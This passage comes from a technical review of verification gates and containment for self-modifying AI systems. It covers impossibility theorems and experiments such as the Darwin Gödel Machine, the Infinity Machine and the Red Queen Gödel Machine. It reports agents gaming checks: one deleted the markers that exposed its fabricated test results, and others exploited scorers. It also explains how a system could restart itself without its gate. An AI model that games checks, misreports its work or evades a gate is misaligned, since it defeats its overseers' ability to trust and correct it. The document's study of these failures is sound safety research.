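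Even a finite check may be too long to complete in practice. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions. In principle a program could work out the best move in each, but no computer could get through them all.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Rice's theorem implies that every gate fails on some program, but it doesn't show what that program looks like or why a self-modifying system would propose it. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Moser, Frolov and colleagues, shows both by constructing a program that defeats a given gate.

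They give a program p a score J(p) of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. The gate V reads the current program p and a candidate q, always stops, and either accepts or rejects q. A sound gate accepts q only if J(q) > J(p), and a complete gate accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p). Their Theorem 1 states that no gate is both sound and complete.

For the proof, let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q contains a copy of the gate and does the following on input 0:

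- It runs V(p, q) to find out what the gate's verdict on q is.
- If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0.
- If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

To run V(p, q), the candidate needs its own complete text. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program like this exists. There are then two cases:

- **The gate accepts q.** Then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0, which is no better than p. The gate has accepted a bad change, so it isn't sound.
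- **The gate rejects q.** Then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1, which is better than p. The gate has rejected a good change, so it isn't complete.

The candidate computes the gate's verdict in advance by running its own copy of the gate. Since the gate always gives the same verdict on the same text, the candidate always behaves in the same way. Making the test longer or more sophisticated doesn't change this, because the candidate runs the whole test, however long it takes.

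The same construction works for a spending limit. The candidate is a purchasing program that orders 10 items a day if the gate accepts it and 3 a day if the gate rejects it. Accepting the program lets the company overspend, while rejecting it is a harmless mistake, because the program would have spent only 60 a day.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that once the current program is fixed, Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their construction adds one way the failure can happen, in which the system that writes the candidates uses what it knows about the gate to tailor them to pass.

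The paper also covers an easier task, in which the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list, if there is one, rather than judge every candidate. The gate may read the code of the program that writes the list. Suppose that program offers a special candidate first and then only copies of the current program. The special candidate outputs 0 if the gate would pick it and 1 if it wouldn't. If the gate picks this candidate, it has picked one that isn't an improvement, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list. Theorem 2 states that every gate of this kind fails on some list. A version of both proofs in the programming language Lean accompanies the paper.

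### Coin flips, secrecy and memory

The candidate works by predicting the gate, but making the gate random doesn't get around Theorem 1. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and has at least a two-thirds chance of giving the right verdict on every proposal. An ordinary program could go through every possible sequence of flips and calculate the gate's chance of accepting. If the gate flips three coins, for example, there are eight equally likely sequences, and if it accepts in six of them, its chance of accepting is 75%. The program accepts whenever that chance is at least a half. Because the gate is right at least two-thirds of the time, the program would always be right. It would be a sound and complete gate without coins, which Theorem 1 rules out, so such a coin-flipping gate can't exist either.

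Secrecy helps more in practice, because a system that has never seen the gate's code can't copy it into a candidate. But the candidate that defeats the gate still exists, and a guarantee has to cover it whether or not anyone knows how to write it. Secrecy also weakens over many rounds, as the system learns a little about how the gate decides from each verdict and a lot more from a reviewer's comments.

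Theorem 1 also applies to a gate that has memory and changes its standards from one proposal to the next, because the gate with any given memory is itself a gate that the theorem covers. The memory only changes which candidate defeats it.

The theorems are about programs, so they don't apply to a gate that relies on a person's decision, and they leave open whether a person could do better. People make mistakes too, and someone reviewing a candidate that calculates their reaction would be in much the same position as an automated gate.

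### The price of never accepting a bad change

Either half of the requirement is easy to meet, since a gate is sound if it rejects every change and complete if it accepts every change. A more useful sound gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts only changes that come with a proof.

Such a gate will fail to accept infinitely many good changes, however good its proof system is. A computer could list every change the gate will ever accept by generating all possible proofs one after another and checking each. No computer can list all the improvements, because confirming that a candidate is better than the current program may require confirming that the current program never stops, and no amount of watching a program run can establish that. The two lists therefore can't be the same. Since the gate is sound, every change it accepts is an improvement, so the lists differ only in the improvements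 it fails to accept.

This statement covers all programs and doesn't show how much a particular company would lose. The purchasing agent's gate loses nothing at first, because the grammar allows only batch sizes and the gate classifies all of them correctly. A gate for programs in a general-purpose language would lose much more, because most useful changes to such programs come without a proof, and writing one can take longer than writing the change.

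### Guarantees within a time limit

The gate can be both sound and complete again if it checks a narrower property. Moser and colleagues check whether a program outputs 1 within T steps, rather than whether it ever does. They also limit the number of candidates and the time the system may take to write each one. The gate runs the current program and every candidate for at most T steps each, and picks the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. According to their Theorem 3, this procedure always finishes, picks only real improvements in the time-limited score, and finds one if any candidate is an improvement.

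The candidate designed to predict the gate no longer works. It would have to run the gate's search, which includes running the candidate itself, so it would have to finish before it had finished. It runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ between proposals, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

The theorem also extends to agents that interact with their surroundings, under stricter conditions. There must be a finite number of steps, actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computing time at each step, and a model of the environment with exactly known probabilities. The gate can then go through every possible course of events. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ of them, so this is a guarantee mainly for small problems. It is also only as good as the model of the environment. (Restricting the language of edits is another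 way to get guarantees back, and often a cheaper one.)

### Six tasks and three improvements

A gate can be perfect for the time-limited score and still let updates ruin a system. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of programs that attempt tasks under a time limit. With six tasks, the original program gets every one right but runs slightly over the limit on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one of the slow tasks but makes it get another slow one wrong.

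| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three updates meet the gate's criterion, so it accepts them. Over the same updates, the program goes from solving every task to solving half of them, a loss the gate does not measure. This happens even though nobody attacks the gate and no candidate contains a copy of it.

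A longer time limit would have revealed the problem, because the slow successes would have counted from the start. Moser and his co-authors therefore suggest a short limit for everyday decisions and an occasional test with a much longer one. They do not establish how fast the true score can fall if the system learns when the longer tests take place.

A spending limit can fail in the same way. If the gate simulates each successor for 30 days, it will accept one that spends 60 a day for those 30 days and 200 on day 31. The purchasing agent's original gate avoids this because it calculates a daily total that holds as long as the batch size and the price stay the same.

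Running more tests can't guarantee that a gate will reject every unsafe system. Gumbau Mezquita considers gates that accept a system if it behaves correctly on a finite set of test inputs. For every such gate, there is a series of versions, each of which behaves correctly on the inputs tested in its round and wrongly on all others. The gate accepts every version, although none of them is safe. This result covers only gates that test behaviour alone. A gate that reads the code or checks a proof may be able to tell such versions from good ones.

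### Whether a certified property survives the next change

Suppose people have established that the current version of a system is safe. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm could tell, before the next self-modification, that the successor will be safe as well. Let P be the safety property and Φ(x) the successor that program x turns into. His theorem makes three assumptions:

- Every program has a successor, and programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
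- A program that never outputs anything lacks P, and so does its successor.
- At least one program has P and a successor without it.

The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor both have P or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time. Matching its successor in this way is itself a property of a program's behaviour. The silent program has this property and the program in the last assumption doesn't, so no algorithm can recognise it in every case.

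Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion, which doesn't follow. He writes that even if people know the current version has P, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the programs on which an algorithm fails may all be programs that lacked P to begin with. In his own example, P means "gives an output for every input", and each modification removes every output except the one for input 0. Any program that has P loses it at the next step, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every program known to have P.

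For other systems, the stronger conclusion holds. One example is a purchasing program that can calculate a batch size for today and every later day, where each self-modification deletes today's entry and moves the rest forward. The system is within its limit if today's entry is at most 5. Whether it will still be within the limit tomorrow depends on the next entry, which could be the result of any calculation. Knowing that today's entry is within the limit doesn't help, and no algorithm can correctly predict tomorrow's entry for every such program.

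The original purchasing agent doesn't have this problem. It can switch between batches of 2 and 4 for ever and its limit will still hold. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no safe version has an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside his theorem, though the system then loses some ability to improve. A sound gate is one such restriction. His result is a good reason to have one, since it shows how little people can predict about a system that changes without a gate.

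He also argues that appointing a second AI to supervise the first would not help. To audit a general AI, the supervisor would have to be just as general, and if it also modifies itself, it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a strong objection to a chain of self-modifying supervisors, but it doesn't apply to a small proof checker that never changes.

### When errors add up or improvement stops

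Most gates in use today are statistical. They estimate whether a change is safe, and sometimes they are wrong. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what happens to such a gate over a very long series of changes. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change in round n, and TPRₙ (for "true positive rate") the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants two things at once:

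δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite
TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

If one safe and one unsafe change arrive in every round, these sums are the average numbers of unsafe and safe changes that the gate lets through. A gate with a constant error rate fails the first requirement, because even at one error in a thousand it keeps letting unsafe changes through forever. So the gate has to become stricter over time, and the question is whether it can do this without rejecting nearly all safe changes.

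Scrivens proves that the two rates are tied together:

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

Here C and β are constants that depend on how well the gate can tell safe changes from unsafe ones, with β between 0 and 1. Lowering δₙ towards zero also lowers TPRₙ. If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ for any p > 1, the sum of the TPRₙ is finite, and improvement eventually stops.

The result assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate looks at, so that no recognisable group of changes contains only safe ones. It also assumes that the two groups don't differ too sharply and that their mixture stays the same from round to round. Finally, it depends on how fast δₙ shrinks. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, like 1/(n ln² n), its total is still finite, and the best possible gate may be able to meet both requirements.

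Scrivens calculates the best that any statistical gate can do over a limited number of rounds. In the main example, the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the designers allow an average of one unsafe change over the whole run. The last column shows a gate that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones.

| Rounds | Permitted chance of accepting an unsafe change | Safe changes accepted by the best statistical gate | Safe changes accepted by the error-free gate |
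|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

Even this strict statistical gate can let unsafe changes through. If an average of one gets through across all rounds, and the rounds are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Scrivens's error-free gate relies on a safety margin. Suppose a controller keeps a robot at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle in a known set of situations, and changing the controller's parameters by one unit moves the robot's path by at most 2 centimetres. Any change of less than 5 units is then safe, so the gate accepts new parameters if they are less than 5 units from the original ones.

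What the gates measure matters more here than the difference between verification and classification, which Scrivens credits for the result. No change near the original controller is unsafe, so the assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap fails there. A statistical gate that measured distance from the original could accept and reject exactly the same changes. There is no overlap for the purchasing agent's gate either, because each batch size is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

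The numbers in the last column also make the error-free gate look better than it is. It can accept changes indefinitely, but every version it accepts lies within the same small distance of the original, so even half a million accepted changes could add up to little overall progress. Going further requires someone to verify a new starting point with its own margin.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the permitted distance were safe, and 8 of the 100 outside it were unsafe. The permitted distance came from an estimate of how quickly perplexity can change, so the results are evidence that the gate works, not a proof. A limit on perplexity is also very different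 from a limit on which machines a model can reach.

### Why a good test score can stop meaning anything

A gate that relies on test scores works only if those scores predict how the system will do on new cases. Ordinary learning theory explains when they do, but it usually assumes that the learner chooses from a fixed family of models, and a self-modifying learner can enlarge that family. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyzes how this affects the theory's guarantees.

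The size of a family here means its capacity, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner sorts points on a line into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. With polynomials of degree 1, it can label any 2 points as it likes. With degree 19, it can do the same for any 20 points. If it has only 20 training examples, it can then match their labels perfectly even if they were chosen by coin flips, so a perfect score is no longer evidence of how it will do on the next example. Yet each increase in degree looks like an improvement, because the larger family always fits the training examples at least as well.

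Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of learning from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, survives self-modification if and only if the capacity of the full set of models the system can reach stays bounded. Limiting each family of models separately isn't enough. A family with only one model has a capacity of 0, but a system that can move through enough such families could end up with any model at all.

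Their remedy is a gate with two tests, and a change must pass both:

- **Validation:** on examples kept apart from training, the new model's error must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the improvement the designers insist on.
- **Capacity:** every model in the new family must belong to a larger family that the designers chose in advance, whose capacity is small enough for the amount of data.

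If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, a model with a measured error of 0.30 can be replaced only by one with a measured error of 0.25 or less. Each measurement could be off by as much as 0.02, so 0.04 of the difference might be luck, but the remaining 0.01 is real. The gate can reuse the same validation examples because ε holds for the whole chosen family at once. But if the true error starts at 0.30 and no model in the family can do better than 0.10, the gate can accept at most 20 changes, because each must lower the true error by at least 0.01.

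These results hold only with high probability. They also assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. A system with unbounded capacity may still learn well in practice without this guarantee, as large neural networks often do.

A system can also learn well without staying within its limits, as when a model predicts prices accurately but still overspends. This matters for containment because people often judge successors by their test results. Wang and his co-authors require that their two tests either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the limit on capacity, because otherwise the system could raise its score by weakening them. An inductive proof requires the same of any gate. In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), they add that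 a system might pass every test of its current behaviour while becoming harder to correct.

### What fixed rules do for a proof

A proof by induction that a system stays within its limits needs fixed rules. If the gate can change, whatever decides which gates are acceptable has to stay fixed instead. However, none of the theorems above shows that a system whose rules change freely will break its limits.

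Fixed rules are not enough, since a gate that never changes can still accept everything. Keeping a flawed gate fixed may even make matters worse, because successive versions of the AI can keep searching for the same flaw.

A fixed gate can be safe if it is allowed to reject some good changes. People sometimes take the impossibility theorems to rule this out, but those theorems apply to gates that must also accept good changes. Alfonseca's gate has to allow every harmless program, Moser's has to accept improvements whenever they are available, and the one Scrivens studies has to keep accepting safe changes forever. A gate without these obligations can enforce the limit, as the purchasing agent's gate does while its assumptions hold. The company loses the good changes that the gate rejects, and it has no general method for finding out how many there are.

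## What self-modifying systems of 2025 and 2026 keep fixed

People who build self-modifying AI systems rarely try to prove that a limit will hold, but most of them prevent the system from changing how it is evaluated. Wei and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of a self-evolving agent. Under this definition, the agent may revise its internal critics and provisional checks, but it can't modify the final assessment, which includes the scoring and the records behind it. The agent must also store accepted revisions and load them in a later run.

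*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes two other systems that change while they run. Gödel Agent relies on monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program in memory as it executes. Live-SWE-Agent revises its own tools while it works on a software problem.

Four other designs differ mainly in how much of the judging the system can change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own prompts and tools. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* lets both agents and evaluators change. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), six AI judges revised the procedure that combines their verdicts.

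| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Infinity Machine | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Coordination protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **May change** | The agent's Python code, including its tools and workflow | Prompts, tools, skills, stored lessons and the procedure for proposing edits | Agents, evaluators and the agent that edits them both | Settings of the procedure that combines verdicts |
| **Stays fixed** | The language models, the tests, the archive and the choice of parents | Scorers, hidden test data, the gate and the budget | The software that computes scores and runs the search | The judges, four basic requirements and the procedure's structure |
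| **What enforces this** | Sandboxes and the search program outside them | A kernel that agents can't write to | The fixed software | Outside checks, plus a vote of the judges |
| **When changes take effect** | When a new agent starts | In the next accepted version | In new agents; for evaluators, at checkpoints | In the next run |
| **What happened** | Test scores roughly doubled; one agent defeated a check | The gate rejected the only self-change; agents exploited four scorers | Slightly better coding agents than with fixed evaluators | Accepted designs rose from two to three of six |

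In all four systems, a change takes effect in a new version, not in the one that proposed it. This still falls short of full-halt redeployment. In the first three, a search program keeps running and can install new versions itself, usually without a person reviewing them first.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the deleted markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the search program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts, proposes a feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to outscore its parent, so the search can pass through worse versions on the way to better ones.

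This gate lets in almost any working successor. Even so, over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in existing Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent did all the editing. One useful change let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. The gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the search hadn't used. It scored 19.0% with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code, which makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned quirks of one model.

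In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same search to stop the model from making up test results. The model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it hadn't used any tool. The agent's software put special markers in the log whenever the model made a real tool call, so a marker in text the model had written itself meant that it was imitating a call. Agents earned a score from 0 to 2 for avoiding this on three programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the functions that looked for the markers, because agents cheated more often when they could read the functions.

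One agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent by removing the code that logged the markers. The check could then no longer detect invented tool calls, and the model could go on making them. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented calls from the output, but the search ranked it below the one that cheated.

The agent couldn't change the function that did the checking, as the usual advice recommends, but that function depended on evidence produced by the agent's own code. The agent didn't follow an instruction meant to protect that code. Keeping the checking function fixed therefore isn't enough if the system can edit the evidence it uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest. They also suggest, as future work, letting agents edit the search program itself, which would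 leave less of the system fixed.

### The Infinity Machine's kernel

The kernel in The Infinity Machine records tool calls itself and never relies on an agent's account of what it ran, which closes the gap that the deleted markers exposed. Ganesan divides the system into this kernel, which holds anything that would let an agent change its own grade, and an editable "genome", which holds anything an agent might legitimately want to change.

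A proposed change to the genome has to pass several checks:

1. It may touch at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. If a single byte of a kernel file differs, the kernel rejects the change.
2. The kernel tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03.
3. The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the old one.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the change waits for a person to review it.

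The last check is sensible because a sudden large gain may well mean that the agent has found a loophole in the test.

In October 2026 Ganesan applied the system to a range of research problems, and it produced four advances on open problems in quantum information. Only one change that the system derived itself reached the gate. It consisted of four short lessons from earlier runs, such as trying a restricted search for a minute before using the whole budget on it. With these notes, the score on the first set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and the held-out score stayed at a perfect 1.000. The gate rejected the change because the cost was 2.02 times as high. Every discovery therefore came from the original genome, and Ganesan acknowledges that he has no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. The results provide little evidence about whether a fixed kernel would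 contain a long series of self-modifications, because the gate accepted none of the system's own changes.

The agents had more success with the scorers. In one task, they had to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two 10-digit numbers. Within two and a half minutes, an agent had cut its network from five parameters to one by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. In another task, agents searched telescope data for planets, which show up as a dip in a star's light when they pass in front of it. They claimed credit for dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a dip can't exceed 100%. After Ganesan tightened that scorer, an agent worked out that single dips still earned unlimited credit and submitted 240 of them. In another case, a formula for partial credit scored a failed solution higher (0.8127) than a valid one (0.80).

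None of this required editing the kernel. The scorers ran as written, and two of Ganesan's verifiers stayed exploitable for a full iteration before he fixed them. The agents sometimes disclosed what they were doing. The one that hid parameters in constants listed this as a risk for reviewers, and the one that submitted 240 dips had explained its plan in its notebook. Ganesan calls reading the notebooks "a cheap detector", but it works only as long as agents write such things down.

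### A score that pointed the wrong way

The Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode, in which an agent chooses the problem and writes the verifier. In place of human approval, the kernel runs the verifier on cases with known answers, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third checks the final result without seeing the verifier.

In one run, the task was to find a smaller sorting network for 31 inputs. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of inputs in order, and the best known one for 31 inputs uses 180. The agent that set up the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so larger networks scored higher:

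| Comparisons | Score it should have received | Score it received |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

All the checks passed. The second agent wrote 23 files meant to fool the verifier, and the verifier rejected every one. It could tell valid networks from invalid ones, but nobody had tested whether better networks got better scores. The mistake did no damage because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the search would have treated that network as a step backwards, and the final report would have left it out.

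Ganesan had made the same mistake on a chip-design task but noticed it before any agent started work. He now recommends checking the direction of the score on known cases. The equivalent mistake in containment would be a gate that consistently enforces its limit but has the inequality reversed.

### What holds still within an epoch

Scorers like these are a good reason to let the judge improve. In an experiment from *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, agents wrote scientific papers and an AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. A reviewer that never changed ended up accepting all 75 of the writers' test papers. It matched human decisions on about 78% of a labelled set of papers, while reviewers from runs that allowed replacement matched 91% to 95%. The margins of error are wide, though, and the reviewers in those runs also accepted about 90% of their own writers' papers.

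The system divides its search into epochs separated by checkpoints. Within an epoch, it doesn't change the current evaluator, the rule that turns the evaluator's verdicts into scores, or the code of any existing agent. The search can still add edited copies of agents and try out new evaluators, but these don't yet affect any agent's score. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with its challengers on labelled data, such as human decisions to accept or reject a paper. It adopts the best one, keeping the current evaluator if there is a tie. If the evaluator is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, so that it doesn't compare agents by two different standards. This is close to what Koch's argument requires, which is that the criterion stay fixed while a judgement is being made.

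The comparison at a checkpoint is only as good as the measurements. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the labelled data, and suppose every measured score is within η of the true one. Then

Q(new evaluator) ≥ Q(old evaluator) − 2η

For example, if η is 5 percentage points, a reviewer measured at 80% could replace one measured at 79% even if their true scores were 75% and 84%, respectively.

The software that computes scores and runs the search never changes, and in the simplest version neither does the labelled data. Some experiments also pool the papers that the replaced reviewer had accepted and give later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The standard for judging reviewers then changes between epochs too, and only the rule for changing it stays fixed. The reviewer produced this way accepted AI-written and human papers at about the same rate, whereas one from a comparison system with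 fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. But the new reviewer agreed with human decisions less often, 80% of the time against 88%.

The main result is on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The best agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), only two more than the best agent from the comparison system (75.0%).

The contribution of the changing evaluators is also doubtful. An AI reviewer judged each patch that the coding agents wrote, and the system replaced this reviewer 11 times. Every promoted reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests. The best coding agent appeared before the last reviewer took over, so the reviewers' verdicts can hardly explain its success, although work on the reviewer may have improved code that the reviewer and the coding agent shared. The last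 reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of correct ones.

Each of these reviewers qualified under the rules by beating the other candidates on the labelled data. This kind of rule picks the best available evaluator, which may still be poor. A gate meant for containment would also need a minimum standard, and if no candidate met it, the gate would have to keep the old evaluator or stop.

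### One approved change to a voting procedure

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, who work at the bank Santander, studied a change to a procedure for reaching joint decisions, the kind of procedure most similar to a modification protocol. Six language models, using different criteria such as proofs, cost or simplicity, assessed six designs for Byzantine consensus, which lets a group of computers agree even if some of them fail or send false information. All six designs already met four fixed requirements, such as tolerating faults in just under a third of the machines.

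How many designs got through depended entirely on the procedure:

| Procedure | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| Any judge can veto | 0 |
| The average score must reach 0.6 | 6 |
| The judges' own procedure | 2 |
| The same procedure after one change | 3 |

The judges devised the third procedure after seeing that vetoes blocked everything. It limits "regret", the gap between a judge's score for a design and its score for its favourite. If a judge gives its favourite 0.9 and another design 0.5, the regret is 0.4. A design also needs enough supporters within a set number of rounds, and it fails if a judge's specific technical objection remains unresolved.

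The judges then proposed new values for settings such as the regret limit. A change needed four of the six votes. It also had to pass outside checks that the procedure would still terminate, keep full records, allow a return to the old version, and accept only designs that met the four requirements. Five judges voted for the change, and the number of accepted designs rose from two to three.

This is a clear example of a supervised rule change, but a weak test of the invariants. All six designs met the four requirements from the start, so no procedure could have broken the most important invariant by accepting a design that failed them. Accepting more designs is not clearly an improvement either, since simple averaging accepted all six. The new procedure also accepts a design that the old one rejected, so a gate that allowed only stricter successors would have blocked the change. The fixed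 requirements provided the protection, and people checked them from outside.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran each procedure once and made a single change. They checked the invariants through logs and review, without a machine-checked proof. They claim only that such a change is feasible.

### Who changed the fixed parts

All of these accounts come from the systems' developers, and their main results measure performance, not containment. Nobody ran the same system with a fixed gate and with an editable one to see which stayed within its limits more often. A guarantee has to cover an unlimited number of changes, and even the longest series tested was short by comparison.

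None of the four papers reports an agent altering anything its designers had put out of reach. That is mildly encouraging, but people find such incidents only if they look for them. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but he notes that he didn't search the logs systematically. A sandbox that held during a few weeks of coding and mathematics also might not hold against a more capable agent with a stronger reason to escape.

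The evidence is clearer that agents can get undeserved scores without changing the fixed part. The gate works as designed, but its design is flawed, as it is when a program's measured score rises while its true score falls. Keeping a test fixed can even make it less reliable over time. Wei and colleagues note that two other self-modifying systems reuse the same tasks to screen one candidate after another. Later candidates then depend on earlier results, so the tasks no longer provide fresh evidence, even if they are kept secret.

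When scorers were bad, people changed them. Ganesan rewrote the scorer for the planet search four times and cancelled a session when he saw agents exploiting the scorer. He also replaced the list of search strategies for mathematics by hand, and the next session on the same problem produced one of the four advances. By his own rules, these were changes to the kernel, which was immutable only for the agents. If Ganesan had been unable to change it too, the agents could have kept getting credit for impossible planets.

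## The case for stopping the system before changing its rules

Ganesan had to rewrite his scorers because agents kept earning credit for impossible planets. Any rule that a system cannot edit may turn out to be wrong in the same way, so people need a way to replace it. They can install the new rule while the system runs or stop the system first. Stopping the system makes several kinds of checks more reliable, but it protects a limit only if people outside the system also control what starts afterwards.

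### Four ways to install a change

Suppose the purchasing company wants to replace its agent's gate. The new gate could arrive in any of four ways:

- **In place:** new code overwrites the gate in memory while the agent is running.
- **Restart by the system itself:** the agent writes a new version of itself to disk, stops, and has the computer start the new version.
- **Partial pause:** the company pauses the parts of the system that use the gate, replaces it and lets them continue. Everything else keeps running.
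- **Full-halt redeployment:** people stop the agent and everything that acts for it, change and check the new version from another machine, and then start it.

Changes made to a running system can reach the software beneath the agent's own files. The forum post *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code* describes BPF, a Linux tool first built for analysing network traffic, which lets a program run code inside the kernel of a running machine and so change how the kernel works. A package for the programming language Julia can add behaviour to a program while the compiler is translating it. Both tools work on existing software that was not designed for them. An engineer who inspected only the agent's code could therefore miss a change to the layer underneath.

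### A restart that the system controls

The paper that contains the reachability theorem also explains why a restart alone gives no protection. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of step. In a process-continuous step, a program edits itself and the same run continues in the edited code. In a process-breaking step, the program outputs its successor and ends, and the computer starts the successor as a new run.

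Stopping a program before changing it removes a restriction, so it may be less safe than it seems. A program that edits itself in place will probably crash if it overwrites the instruction it is executing. A program that ends first avoids this problem, and if its modifier always outputs one particular text, it can install any kernel in a single process-breaking step.

The purchasing agent could use such a step to write a version of itself without a gate, stop, and restart with no spending limit. It could get the same result by waiting for an operator's nightly restart, if the machine loads whatever the agent left on the disk. Intruders on BSD systems got past securelevels in much the same way, by editing a startup script and waiting for a reboot.

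### Pausing only the affected parts

Engineers have worked on partial pauses for decades, mostly for systems that must keep running. In *The evolving philosophers problem*, Kramer and Magee (1990) proposed rules for changing a system's structure without relying on the details of what its parts are doing. Their solution was to update a part only when it is quiescent, a stricter condition than being idle.

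Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, show the difference with a website. It consists of a portal, an authentication service, a processing service and a database. A customer's request passes through them in this order:

1. The portal asks the authentication service for a token, a piece of encrypted text that identifies the customer.
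2. The portal sends the token to the processing service along with the request.
3. The processing service asks the authentication service to verify the token.
4. The processing service does the work, using the database.

Between the first and third steps, the authentication service is idle. Suppose an engineer installs a new version with stronger encryption during this gap. The new version can't read tokens made by the old one, so it rejects a customer who logged in properly. Either version alone would have handled the whole request correctly.

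Under Kramer and Magee's rule, the engineer has to wait until all work that might still need the authentication service has finished, and block new work of that kind until the update is over. This is safe, but here it means stopping the portal and the processing service too. Other researchers proposed a looser condition called tranquillity (unrelated to the rule about security labels), which lets a part change if it has finished its share of a transaction or hasn't yet begun it. But the condition covers only a transaction and the ones it starts directly. The authentication service has finished its share of the portal's transaction and hasn't begun its share of the processing service's, so tranquillity permits the update that fails.

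Baresi and colleagues propose a condition called version consistency, under which each request and all the smaller requests it triggers must use either the old version of a part or the new one, but not both. They used a model checker to verify an algorithm that enforces this. Version consistency gives the same guarantee as quiescence with less interruption.

The guarantee assumes that every transaction ends within a bounded time and that transactions don't interfere with one another. An ordinary website may come close to meeting these conditions, but an agent with a memory doesn't, because what it stores during one task affects how it does the next. There may never be a moment when everything that began under the old rules has finished.

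Even finding a moment to pause the system can be difficult. According to *Dynamic Software Updating in Java* (2025), live updates in Java generally wait for a safe point, such as the end of a method, where the system can stop all the program's threads. If the code to be replaced is active, the system delays or refuses the update. A method with a long-running loop may never reach a suitable point unless programmers split up the code inside the loop in advance. Many AI agents are essentially one long loop that calls the model, carries out an action and starts again, so their designers would have to build in a place to stop.

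### When both versions are correct and the update isn't

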